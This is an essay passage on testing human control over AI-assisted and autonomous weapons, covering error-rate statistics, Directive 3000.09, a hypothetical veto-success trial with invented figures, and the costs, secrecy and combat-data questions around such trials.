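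A small error rate can be intolerable when attacks are frequent. At 1,000 attacks a day, an error rate of 1% means 10 wrongful attacks, and 4.9% means 49. A trial of 60 engagements with no errors would not rule out the higher rate.

The engagements also have to be independent. If one crew carries out all 300 in one clear week with one version of the software, the trial has tested only that crew, in that weather, with that software. Twenty crews with 15 engagements each would show far more about how crews perform in general.

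Adding more engagements to a trial does not correct for differences between the trial and the war. Suppose the true error rate is 0.1% by day and 8% at night. A daytime trial of 300 engagements has about a 74% chance of producing no errors. The testers would then report an upper bound of 1%, which is correct only for daytime attacks. If half the attacks in the war happen at night, the overall error rate is about 4%.

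### What the rules require testers to do

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures, and developers must test again after changes to the system. Ship and base defences are exempt from the senior review but not from the testing. However, the directive sets no minimum number of test engagements and no maximum error rate, and it does not require testers to count how many wrong attacks an operator stops.

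It also covers weapons. Probasco lists it among the policies that guide military AI, but its testing rules presumably do not apply to planning software such as Maven, which does not fire weapons itself. This gap is serious because a wrong label in Maven can lead to the same strike as a wrong target profile in a munition.

The adopted Geneva report requires much less because, according to Human Rights Watch, it lost its references to development and reliability. It still requires that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects. A state can hardly claim to understand them without testing the weapon, so some duty to test probably follows. But a state could test the weapon thoroughly without its crew and still meet that requirement.

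| Question | Directive 3000.09 | Geneva report |
|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | Yes, within the U.S. Department of Defense | No |
| Must tests include enemy countermeasures? | Yes | Not expressly |
| Must developers test again after changes? | Yes | Not expressly |
| Must testers measure how often a veto works? | No | No |

### A trial of control itself

To find out whether people control a weapon, testers have to make it go wrong and see whether anyone stops it. The following design is hypothetical, but existing simulators could run every part of it.

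Ten ordinary crews, chosen at random, each work three 12-hour shifts. In each shift the weapon proposes 400 attacks, 10 of them wrong, so the whole trial includes 300 wrong proposals among 12,000. The errors are rare enough that operators can't simply wait for them. In some, the software has labelled a fire engine as a launcher, and in others a bus stops beside a real launcher after the operator has looked. A separate team plays the enemy and may set out decoys and jam the links. The manufacturer may not change the software during the trial or learn what the errors are.

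The main score is the share of wrong attacks that the crew stops before the last moment at which stopping is possible. A stop command that jamming delays counts as a failure, however quickly the operator sent it. Testers must also count how many correct attacks the crew stopped, since an operator who stops everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

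| Part of the shift | Link | Wrong attacks | Stopped in time | Veto success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six hours | Clear | 75 | 66 | 88% |
| First six hours | Jammed | 75 | 36 | 48% |
| Last six hours | Clear | 75 | 54 | 72% |
| Last six hours | Jammed | 75 | 18 | 24% |
| Whole trial | Mixed | 300 | 174 | 58% |

For a night attack through heavy jamming at the end of a shift, the relevant figure is 24%, not the overall 58%, which doesn't describe any situation a commander will face. That 24% comes from only 75 cases, so the true value could be anywhere from about 15% to 35%, and differences between crews make the real uncertainty larger. These results would give a commander good reason to rely on tight authorised limits in the last six hours rather than on the veto.

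The army should decide before the trial what score is good enough and for which use. If it waits for the results, it may accept a score, such as 58%, that it would have rejected beforehand. It should also run the same scenarios without a crew. If an unsupervised weapon with a small search area makes no more wrong attacks than a supervised weapon with a larger area, supervision is preventing fewer wrong attacks than the limit on search area.

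Operators will know that they are in a trial and that no one can die, because no design can fully hide this. They will therefore probably score somewhat higher than they would in war, so an army should treat 88% as the most it can hope for there.

*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a schedule for European defence software that starts with adversarial tests and trials of jam-resistant links in 2026 and 2027, and leaves validation with real operators under realistic conditions until 2029 and 2030. Armies are already using such software in combat, though this order may make sense for engineers.

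### Cost, secrecy and combat data

The trial described above needs 360 hours of simulated operations. Five simulators, each running one shift a day, would complete it in six days, less time than a DASH sprint takes. Writing good scenarios and paying the enemy team would cost more than the simulator time, but the total would still be small compared with the $2.3 billion that, according to CSIS, the Pentagon requested for Maven and a companion system for 2027.

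Outdoor trials with real jammers and aircraft are expensive, so testers could run most trials in simulators and use a few outdoor runs to check that the simulators are accurate. If crews stop 48% of wrong attacks in a simulator but 20% on a range, the simulator is wrong and the testers need to fix it. Repeated testing is also expensive for software that changes every 90 days. An army could replay recorded scenarios automatically after each update, and bring back the crews when an update changes what they see, how long they have to decide or how often the software errs.

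Secrecy is a more serious problem. An enemy who read that crews miss most errors in snow or under a certain kind of jamming would know when to attack. But an army can publish the number of crews, the number of planted errors and the overall score while giving the details only to inspectors with security clearance. It can also let allies take part, as the Air Force did in DASH, though the drawback there was that the organisers used unclassified stand-ins for real data. A trial of control might therefore have to take place in secret, with outsiders checking the method instead of watching the runs.

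Some officers would say that war is a better test than trials. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the U.S. Air Force's special operations command, said that an AI tool had saved many aircraft in the Iran campaign and that his service had used it out of necessity (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). CSET recommends deploying decision-support software in command centres during real operations, partly to give its engineers feedback. Combat has the real enemy, fatigue and fear that trials lack, and it exposes faults that testers did not foresee.

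But combat rarely reveals the right answer, since a strike can destroy the evidence. An operator who wrongly stops an attack will probably never find out. Conley may be right about the aircraft, but knowing how many the tool saved requires an estimate of how many would have been lost without it. Commanders also choose where to use new software, so it may look good because they used it on easy targets. And an army can't plant a wrong attack in a real war to see whether the operator notices, so it has to wait for real errors, which kill people.

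Combat records are most useful for making trials realistic. They can show how fast proposals arrived, how long each one stayed on the screen, when the links failed and how many hours the operator had been awake. Testers can replay those hours in a simulator and add proposals for wrong attacks. If crews stop 80% of the wrong attacks when they have 60 seconds to review each proposal, but the records show that operators in combat had 20, the army can't assume that crews will stop 80% in combat.
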